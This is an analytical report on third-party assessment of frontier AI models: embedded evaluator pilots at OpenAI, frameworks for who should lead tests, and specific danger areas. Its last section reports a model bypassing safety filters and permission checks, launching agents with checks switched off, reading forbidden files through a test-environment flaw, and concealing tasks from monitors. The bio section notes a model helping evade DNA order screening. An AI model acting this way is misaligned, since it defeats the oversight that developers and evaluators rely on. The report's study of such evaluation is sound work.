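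Employees learn much of what they know from colleagues. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

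A company has some reason to keep track of these conversations. An engineer may not know which details of an unrelated project are secret, and evaluators who could interrupt anyone at any time would disrupt a lot of work. But the rule is most likely to deter the people evaluators most need to hear from. Someone who thinks their manager has ignored a danger may not want the company to know they contacted Apollo.

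In October, OpenAI gave its staff another reason to be cautious when it dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and that conduct considered normal a month earlier might now get people fired. They are hardly neutral. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on handling sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an outsider will probably say less.

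According to Von Arx, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages would show what employees tell one another when no evaluator is present. They might also reveal that one team knows something another team needs, as when an OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who relied on interviews would have needed to find that team and ask the right question.

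The case against Slack access is that the messages contain much that is unrelated to safety, including personal matters. OpenAI could partly address this by opening only the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents.

### How a finding leaves the building

Apollo can talk to an OpenAI engineer whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but it can't publish what the engineer says without further confirmation. If the engineer says that one of the company's monitors was off for a week, Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, give it two options. It can establish the fact independently, perhaps by finding a gap in the monitoring records, or it can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct.

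Attestation protects both sides from mistakes, since the engineer may have misunderstood or may be talking about a different monitor. A formal statement is also better evidence than a remark over lunch, because the company has to stand behind it. But OpenAI can decline to give one, even if the engineer was right. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Asking could also expose the engineer, since OpenAI may be able to guess who knew about the monitor.

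OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the report, including evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for a removal just because a finding makes the company look bad. In practice these two reasons may be hard to separate, because the details of a security failure are often both confidential and embarrassing.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work was an essential part of the agreement. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". It lets readers tell whether evaluators looked and found nothing or weren't allowed to look. Transluce has similar rights and will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

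METR's November report on AI-assisted research at Anthropic described the company's heavy redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves. NPR reported that the published conclusions still raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and that some people called for new regulation.

Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it, a restriction that may be the strictest in any of these arrangements. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was also internal-only. If Transluce discovered similar behaviour in December, it could not tell the public or the companies that might be attacked next.

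Transluce could report problems to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its complete findings without redactions. It can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This is a real safeguard because the committee is independent of the executives who run the company. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so outsiders still depend on somebody within the wider organisation to act. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious problems eventually go to a government body if the company has failed to deal with them.

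### The dispute over Apollo's access

By early December 2026, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

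OpenAI's announcement in November had been broader. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, records of how staff had intervened in training, monitoring systems, and researchers who could explain the context. The word "selected" left OpenAI some choice over what to share. Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests more could follow.

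Still, if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo's access was too limited to assess the claims it had set out to test. Examining one part of one model's training might reveal an incentive for subversion in that part, but it can't rule out such incentives in the rest of the training. That part also contains no record of what models did during internal use, so Apollo could not test its third claim at all. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo. Its founder had already criticised the programme in November, so the memo does not come from a neutral party, but readers can easily check its reasoning against Apollo's list.

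EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, before the dispute, Apollo said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo accepted them anyway. An evaluator offered weak terms can refuse them and learn nothing, or accept them and risk giving the company credit for openness it hasn't shown. Accepting is easier to defend when the evaluator can criticise the terms in public, as Meinke did.

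Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, responded that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. OpenAI has a lot to lose if outsiders stop believing this, because it argues that the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models and that companies can host third-party evaluators instead. That argument is much weaker if the evaluators say they can't see enough. Talks about Apollo's access were still going on when Faisal reported on them on 5 December, less than three weeks into a four-month pilot.

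## How should one decide who leads an assessment?

Apollo chose the claims it wanted to test at OpenAI, but OpenAI controlled how much of a model's training Apollo could examine, so neither fully led the assessment. Choosing the question, building the test, running it and interpreting the result can each be done by a different body. The developer or a government usually decides what follows, such as postponing a launch, even when outsiders do everything else. But an alarming result achieves little if the decision-maker is free to ignore it.

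### Kenya writes the tasks and others run them

In July 2025 an international network of government AI institutes jointly tested AI agents. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to work out who did what. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test material into Kiswahili. The leads ran Kenya's tasks on the models and scored the answers with their own tools. There is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

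This brought risks that matter in Kenya into an international test. But the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice its errors had little control over it. Adan and colleagues can't show that the division of work caused the errors, and Kenya may have preferred this role. Still, a body that only writes tasks depends on others to repeat the test when the next model comes out.

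Giving one body too many jobs is also risky. A US executive order from June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set a classified standard for models' hacking abilities and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while security agencies keep the final decision.

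### Who should build the test?

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, concentrate on building the test, and compare four ways of doing it.

| Who builds it | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute such as AISI | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to help other evaluators grow |
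| A government institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants | More evaluators, repeated tests, freedom to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

To choose between them, the abstract offers nine criteria, though the memo itself numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

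- What expertise does the risk call for? A test about viruses needs virologists.
- How secret is the information? Some tests require classified data, but much of the work on biological risk does not.
- How urgent is the test? If harm could come soon and no good test exists, the quickest builder should get the job.
- How much does the builder want to prevent the harm? The worse the harm, the more this matters, and the stronger the case for a publicly accountable body.

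The other four concern the method:

- How much access to the model does the builder need? A list of questions can work for any model, but drawing out one model's full ability may take many rounds of trial and error on that model. If people will be able to download and retrain the model, the builder must be able to retrain it too.
- What will the test cost, including expert time and computing?
- What technical skills does it take, such as prompting or examining a model's inner workings?
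- Can others verify that the test works? This is easier if the builder documents it well, follows existing standards, or uses a method that other researchers have repeated.

Thurnherr and colleagues then sort the candidates in two steps. They first ask who is capable of building the test, given the skills, secrecy, access and money it requires. They then look for the most suitable of the capable candidates, meaning the one that would work fast enough and is independent enough for the risk. A builder with a conflict of interest can still qualify if a public body would notice soon enough that a test didn't work.

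The method can assign different leads within a single risk area. Thurnherr and colleagues favour government institutes for tests of detailed bioweapon instructions when those tests involve classified information and deep model access. To test whether a model makes public information easier to use, they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can verify.

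The criteria have no weights, which is a problem when they conflict. Suppose a harm is imminent and catastrophic, and the developer could build a test in two weeks while the government needs six months. Urgency favours having the developer lead, but incentives favour the government. Thurnherr and colleagues don't intend their framework as an algorithm, so someone still has to judge which criterion matters more.

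### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and looks at who does each in nine industries. The cases are civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All the examples are American except the one on platforms, which is from the European Union.

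Their three-step logic begins with criticality, which is high when the possible harm to others is severe, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive, or a company's claims are expensive to check. When criticality is high, a public body needs to conduct the audit or appoint the auditor. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standard.

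Stein and colleagues next consider efficiency, asking who already has the staff, expertise and access, or could get them quickly. If there are thousands of products, a government can't check every one, and private firms may have to do most of the audits. The final step is to choose the kind of auditor that meets both needs.

US public bodies are heavily involved in developing aircraft audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. But in audits of radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body checks the auditors.

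Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in frontier AI tests that concern critical risks, require access beyond ordinary prompting, and use sensitive information. The testing team could include officials, experts they appoint and senior staff from the developer. Private firms could handle standard benchmarks and most audits of a company's management and security, under public supervision. A country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this work, and gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen people. These are rough estimates from 2024, when the industry was much smaller.

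The comparison offers only limited guidance for AI. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on criticality and other factors, such as how few companies dominate it. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged about 2.7, aviation 2.4, and radio devices and accounting 1.4. Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.9, from just above radio devices to above nuclear cybersecurity. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore also disagree about who should test it. Some of the measures are also crude. For example, Stein and colleagues used the length of an industry's technical standards as a proxy for how uncertain its risks are.

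Stein and colleagues also describe who does the auditing without measuring how well it works. Heavy public involvement in aviation does not prove that public involvement is why aircraft are safe. They also expect public scrutiny to help keep government auditors independent, but that requires the public to be able to see the auditors' work. When the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026, an official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

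### Where the two frameworks differ

Neither framework has the same party lead every assessment. Both give governments a larger role when the harm is severe and the information is secret, and rely on a supervised market of private evaluators for much of the rest. This agreement is weaker support than it would be from two unrelated teams, because Thurnherr and colleagues adapted their framework from the earlier paper, and Stein and Trager worked on both.

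The two approaches differ most in where they start. Suppose only the developer can currently retrain a model well enough to find out how dangerous it could become. Thurnherr and colleagues start with capability, so the developer is the only candidate to lead, and they would then ask whether others can check its work. Stein and colleagues start with criticality, so they would want a public body involved from the outset and would have it build the skills it lacks.

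For a model that comes out next month, it is more realistic to choose who leads by first considering who is able to do the assessment. OpenAI took roughly this approach with gpt-oss, running the retraining experiments itself and having outsiders review them. This is worse as a permanent rule, because outsiders won't learn to lead assessments if they never get the chance.

The frameworks also differ on who should build tests. Stein and colleagues expect almost everyone, including developers, to help build them, but are stricter about who collects and judges the evidence. Thurnherr and colleagues are also concerned about who builds the test, with good reason, because honest judging can't make up for a test that is too easy to reveal the danger. Only Thurnherr and colleagues include urgency in their criteria.

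### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes. Internal teams know their own systems best. Few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. In September 2026 the Forum's *Publications* listed no newer report on the subject.

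The Forum sees three roles for outsiders. They can confirm the company's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or checking whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can also examine the same safety claims with methods of their own, as METR and Apollo do. Or they can supplement the company's staff with specialist knowledge or extra capacity. Outsiders lead only when they use their own methods. The Forum concedes that outsiders may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise.

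Many governments also rely on companies to test themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Of these, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, and some do both.

The Forum is right that outsiders can't replace internal testing, because a developer has to make decisions throughout training and no outside body could supply every result in time. But that isn't a reason to let the developer choose the question and interpret the answer when a profitable launch depends on the result, just as restaurants checking their own kitchens isn't a reason to do without inspectors.

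Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. Stein and colleagues mention oil companies, which did not always share their research on climate change, and the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information. Those auditors came from outside the company, so using an outside assessor is not enough if the assessor also has a conflict of interest.

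Capable evaluators are scarce, but in part because developers give outsiders limited access, information and time, as Charnock and colleagues note. The Forum's advice is also partly circular. It suggests targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold. If that judgment rests on the developer's own tests, the developer could avoid a stronger test because its own were weak.

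Internal results can be more alarming than outside ones, even when the company has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's own evidence about Astra's hacking ability was more alarming than Irregular's. Such results are easier to believe than reassuring ones, because a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that delays its product. An alarming internal result can therefore justify precautions straight away, without the outside check that a reassuring one needs.

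### What developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence, from outside the field of dangerous capabilities, about which questions developers neglect. It examines 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It scores how much detail they give on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Scores range from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did and found.

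Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies necessarily covered it. A developer's report, however, scored zero for every topic it omitted.

The interviews help explain the omissions. Someone at a for-profit developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content, which can embarrass a company, received the most consistent attention. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, though developers had already shown they could report them.

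Outsiders could not fill every gap. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and third parties had little on this either, because the companies hold the facts. Outsiders can study bias by prompting a model, but they cannot learn what its moderators earn that way.

Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as AISI, METR and Apollo, which cover subjects like biosecurity. They also scored how much detail each report gave without judging the quality of the evaluation. Developers may well have stronger reasons to test for weapons than for bias. The study still supports giving outsiders some control over the choice of questions and requiring developers to disclose information that only they have.

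### A procedure for an invented danger

These sources can be combined into a short procedure:

1. Name the decision that depends on the result and who will make it.
2. Rate how severe and uncertain the harm is, how secret the information is, and how hard it is to check a claim. Someone other than the developer should do this, since low ratings could leave the developer in charge.
3. For each job, list who has the necessary skills, clearance, access and money, or could soon get them.
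4. If the ratings are high, let a public body, or an outsider it appoints, choose the question and interpret the result. If they are low, choose the quickest capable body.
5. If only the developer can do a job, let it, but have someone else check the work.
6. Agree in advance which results will lead to which actions.

Suppose a new model seems able to work out from inspection records and weather data when and where a dam would be easiest to breach. A breach could drown thousands of people, and nobody knows how much the model adds to what an engineer could do alone. Governments keep some of the weak points secret, and only specialists can tell whether an answer is right. All the ratings are high, so the jobs might go to these bodies:

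| Job | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The national dam-safety agency | It knows which weaknesses are real and secret |
| Building the test | Dam engineers and AI evaluators under contract to the agency | Neither group has all the skills, and invented dams can keep most secrets out of the test |
| Running it | An AI evaluator, on the developer's servers | It knows how to draw out a model's full ability, and the model stays with the developer |
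| Interpreting the result | A panel that the agency appoints, with nobody who built the test | The builders may overlook flaws in their own work |
| Deciding what follows | The developer, under a rule it published before the test | It controls the launch, and others can see whether it keeps to the rule |

If the launch is three weeks away and the agency needs six months, the developer should run a quick test of its own. An alarming result would be enough to hold back the dangerous ability. After a reassuring one, the developer could release the model with that ability blocked until the agency finishes its test.

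The arrangement need not be permanent. In several industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation, public bodies learned from continued access to information and wrote more standardized guidelines. Private auditors could then take over work that officials had done. Once engineers agree on a standard dam test, a private laboratory could run it on each new model, and the agency could spend its time checking the laboratory.

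## Which dangerous-capability assessments should third parties lead?

The dam example was invented, but the same procedure works for six dangers that already worry developers, governments or both: biological and chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, scheming, and large-scale manipulation. In all six, someone other than the developer should choose the main question and interpret the result. That might be a nuclear weapons laboratory in one area and a small non-profit in another. Classified knowledge is a reason to put a government in charge, but it decides who should lead in fewer cases than one might expect.

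AISI compares the four methods that evaluators mostly use. Question sets are the cheapest. A language model marks the answers using criteria written by experts, and evaluators calibrate its marks against human scores. In agent tasks, the model uses tools to work through a long problem, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system. In expert red teaming, experts either follow the steps of a fixed scenario or pursue an open goal such as "make a lot of money". Human uplift trials compare people's results with and without the model. They come closest to measuring how much the model would help someone cause harm, but they are slow and hard to design. AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

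A developer's incentives also differ between areas. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, and calls the model the world's most "aligned". Security companies will pay for a model that can find flaws, so a high hacking score can help sales even though it may also delay a launch. But customers don't want a model that deceives its owner, so a developer's reassuring result deserves more suspicion when it concerns scheming than when it concerns hacking.

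### Biological and chemical weapons

Developers already assume their best models can help people make known chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which means it could significantly help people who have basic technical training make such weapons. The next level, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model would reach it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

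For known weapons, then, the urgent question is whether the safeguards work. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards before OpenAI launched the model in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI provided versions with full safeguards, a version with the biology filters off, and a "railfree" version with no biological safeguards. It suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose the methods.

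The knowledge tests showed no dramatic change. With the filters off, the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology questions, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 22%. It did a little better than its predecessor on human pathogens and worse on molecular biology. SecureBio also asked it to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on these tasks and beat the published baselines on some.

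The refusal results were more worrying. One benchmark tests whether an agent will help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request even with the filters off, but this one refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request, so the public would still have had some protection. But attackers sometimes get past filters, and developers may switch them off for approved researchers, so it helps if the model also refuses.

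This is a good argument for letting specialists lead on known weapons. Three more points on a virology test would not have changed OpenAI's rating, whereas the refusal result led to a different model. Specialists can also keep testing after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts, ranging from the most dangerous topics to ordinary biology. SecureBio now runs them regularly on models from ten developers, having found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. A system card would not show this change because it describes a model at launch.

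A developer could reply that it has far more evidence than SecureBio can collect in three weeks. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 included red teaming by specialists, long virology tasks, and a 16-hour exercise. In the exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert on language models, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. One test of biological design included results from 57 skilled people for comparison.

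Outsiders built much of Anthropic's portfolio of dangerous-capability tests. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific consultancy, helped develop the virology tasks. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics provided the design test, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise with Anthropic. The expertise is already outside the company, but Anthropic still chooses which tests count and makes the final judgement. It could hand over both decisions without losing any of the evidence.

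When a panel is small, whoever picks the experts has a lot of influence over the result. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. SecureBio's tests cover only biology, so the case for having a specialist group lead chemical weapons assessments is weaker until a comparable group exists for chemistry.

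New weapons are a harder case. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. Reviewers found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A test with experts could therefore overstate how far a less skilled team would get, and a test with novices would miss what a skilled team could do.

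The company that wants to sell the model should not make such a close decision. A government institute should lead this assessment, as Thurnherr and colleagues recommend for tests of advanced bioweapon instructions. But its panel should include specialists from outside government, since the CB-2 question is about what the world's best experts know, and few of them work in government. A slow test could delay a model that would also help vaccine researchers, but the developer can release the model with the riskiest biology blocked while testing continues, as Anthropic did with the general-release version of Mythos 5.1.

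### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Secrecy determines who should lead assessments of nuclear weapons capabilities. An evaluator has to know whether the model's answers are correct, and the correct answers to the most sensitive questions are state secrets. Even the marking scheme could help someone design a weapon. A private group could write questions from published books, but it would struggle to judge which of the model's answers went beyond them. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some private staff can get security clearances, but private organisations cannot develop tests from the most sensitive material.

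Government specialists can explore a model by hand and judge whether its help would save a weapons programme time. They can also use a set of questions if the developer lets them run the model on a secure government system, so that neither the questions nor the answers leave that system. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 and later helped the company build a filter that distinguishes worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

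The public can see much less of nuclear testing than of biology testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a chapter on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear ones, so neither card gives a nuclear score that outsiders could question. Nuclear risk gets lower priority partly because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a model cannot supply either.

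If a government agency leads the assessment, citizens have to trust it even though it explains very little and may want its own country's AI companies to succeed. The agency could still publish the model version, the dates, the kind of access it had, and whether the result crossed a threshold it had set beforehand, without revealing how to build a weapon. A second laboratory with the same clearances could repeat the test. Most countries have no nuclear weapons programme and would still depend on the few that do, which is a reason to share at least the conclusions with allies.

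Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They depend less on secret designs than nuclear weapons do, so a private evaluator with radiation specialists could run much of the test under government supervision. But a government may well keep secret which materials are easiest to steal and where, so the government should still choose the scenarios.

### Cyberattack

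In some hacking tests, a model must find or exploit a single flaw, while in others it must take over a whole network. Anthropic reported five of its own evaluations of Claude Opus 5, including one based on the Firefox browser, alongside network tests by AISI. Separate tests are useful because the skills don't always improve together. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding software flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at turning them into attacks.

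AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which simulate an organisation's computer systems. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's security design went through a review, as a careful company's would. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help.

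GPT-6.2 Astra did this 12 times out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Twelve runs may seem too few for a firm conclusion, but successes are informative when they are this consistent. If the runs were independent and the true success rate were p, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be p^12. The lowest rate compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is:

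p^12 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78, or about 78%

That figure applies only to this network and these conditions, which favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The test is strong evidence that the model can get through a reasonably well-protected network on its own. It is much weaker evidence of what the model could do against a company whose staff would notice an intruder in the first hour, or of what a customer can do with the public version.

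The criteria conflict here. The possible harm is severe and the matter is urgent, which favours whoever can test fastest. Much of the knowledge is not classified, so Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several third parties to build tests in which evaluators only send prompts. Results are unusually easy to verify, because the model either got into the system or did not. A developer would therefore struggle to misreport a success, though it could still choose a test that is too difficult for the model to pass.

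A government institute should still lead the tests of whole networks, mainly because organisations such as hospitals and electricity companies need the results to prepare for attacks, whether or not they use OpenAI's products. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. A private evaluator could publish the same numbers, but it has no duty to warn a country and knows less about which systems matter most. Private firms are well placed to run the standard tests, attack the safeguards, and repeat the government's work.

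But governments hack too. An intelligence agency that discovers a model is excellent at hacking might prefer to use it secretly, so a body whose job is testing should lead. AISI belongs to Britain's science department and its American counterpart to the Department of Commerce, so both are better choices than the National Security Agency. Their separation from intelligence agencies is not perfect, since the centre that advised on Zero Energy is part of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. A private firm with the same access would be a useful check, because it could publish an alarming result that the government had withheld.

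The developer should also keep running its own attacks. OpenAI's specialists got further with GPT-6 Astra than the outside firm Irregular did, and a successful attack should count no matter who carried it out.

### Autonomous action and automated AI research

People worry about automated AI research because a model that can improve AI on its own might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. METR has repeatedly tested models for this ability, and its methods changed considerably during 2026.

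At first the assessment could rely mostly on hard tasks. One was a machine-learning problem with no published solution, so a model could not recall the answer. Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *METR*, an online summary of the assessment. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test these insights. Mythos Preview was still a poor judge of which ideas were good, and it drew overconfident conclusions.

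In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were no longer hard enough to show the limit of the model's ability, so METR needed other evidence to conclude that the model's progress was roughly in line with the trend.

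By September, much of that other evidence came from the developer. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who works on measuring AI research. It added a few tests of its own during ten business days of remote access, including a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) found the next model, Mythos 5.2, substantially better at tasks with answers that are easy to check. It considered full automation of AI research unlikely, but was not certain.

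The limits of task-based tests are becoming a general problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. A task that takes a human expert a month is expensive to write, and evaluators need a human's result to compare with the model's.

Besides the model's ability, evaluators need to assess whether AI has already made a company's research much faster. METR (2026) tried to assess both for Claude Opus 5.5, using five tasks to test the model's ability. Such tasks cannot show whether the company's research has sped up. One of Anthropic's reasons for ruling out dangerous acceleration was that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Checking this requires knowing which projects the company is running, how long they take,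 and how long they would have taken without AI. All of this is secret, and evaluators who lack it cannot make up for that by writing better tests.

Anthropic and METR drew different conclusions from similar evidence. Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement under its own definition, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as below that level. When the evidence is this ambiguous, whoever interprets it has a lot of power. A developer has a strong interest in the answer, because it may have to slow down its most valuable work if it finds dangerous acceleration.

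Evaluators working inside the company should therefore lead. The developer would collect the data, but the evaluators would decide which measures to use and how to interpret them. METR did something close to this in its October assessment of Anthropic. It had less control over its pre-release tests, for which Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, although METR approved the final text. METR also said its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify that Anthropic had kept to any particular threshold, so a company should not present such a test as proof of compliance.

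Developers have a serious objection that the evidence could itself be dangerous. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted the October report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI research is the danger, publishing a detailed account of what speeds it up could make things worse. This is a reason to limit publication, but it doesn't determine who should lead the assessment. METR could show the full evidence to a government institute or a second evaluator, which could publicly confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion.

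The same evaluators can assess whether a company's AI agents could act for long periods without humans' permission or knowledge. METR's study of four companies in early 2026 combined tests of the agents' abilities with attacks on the companies' monitoring. Outsiders need access to the real monitors to carry out such attacks.

### Scheming against the developer

A model can be dangerous in this way only if it would act against its developer and could do so without being caught, so evaluators test both. They give the model an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. They might test what it can hide by asking it to complete a secret task while another system monitors it, or to keep certain thoughts out of its written reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at both kinds of concealment. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder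 to monitor.

Anthropic also searched the records of its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, Mythos 5.1 had bypassed a safety filter or a faulty permission check, or started other agents with such checks switched off. It seems to have done this to finish the user's task, not for any purpose of its own. An outside tester found that the model had used a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, and Anthropic rated this as a minor incident.

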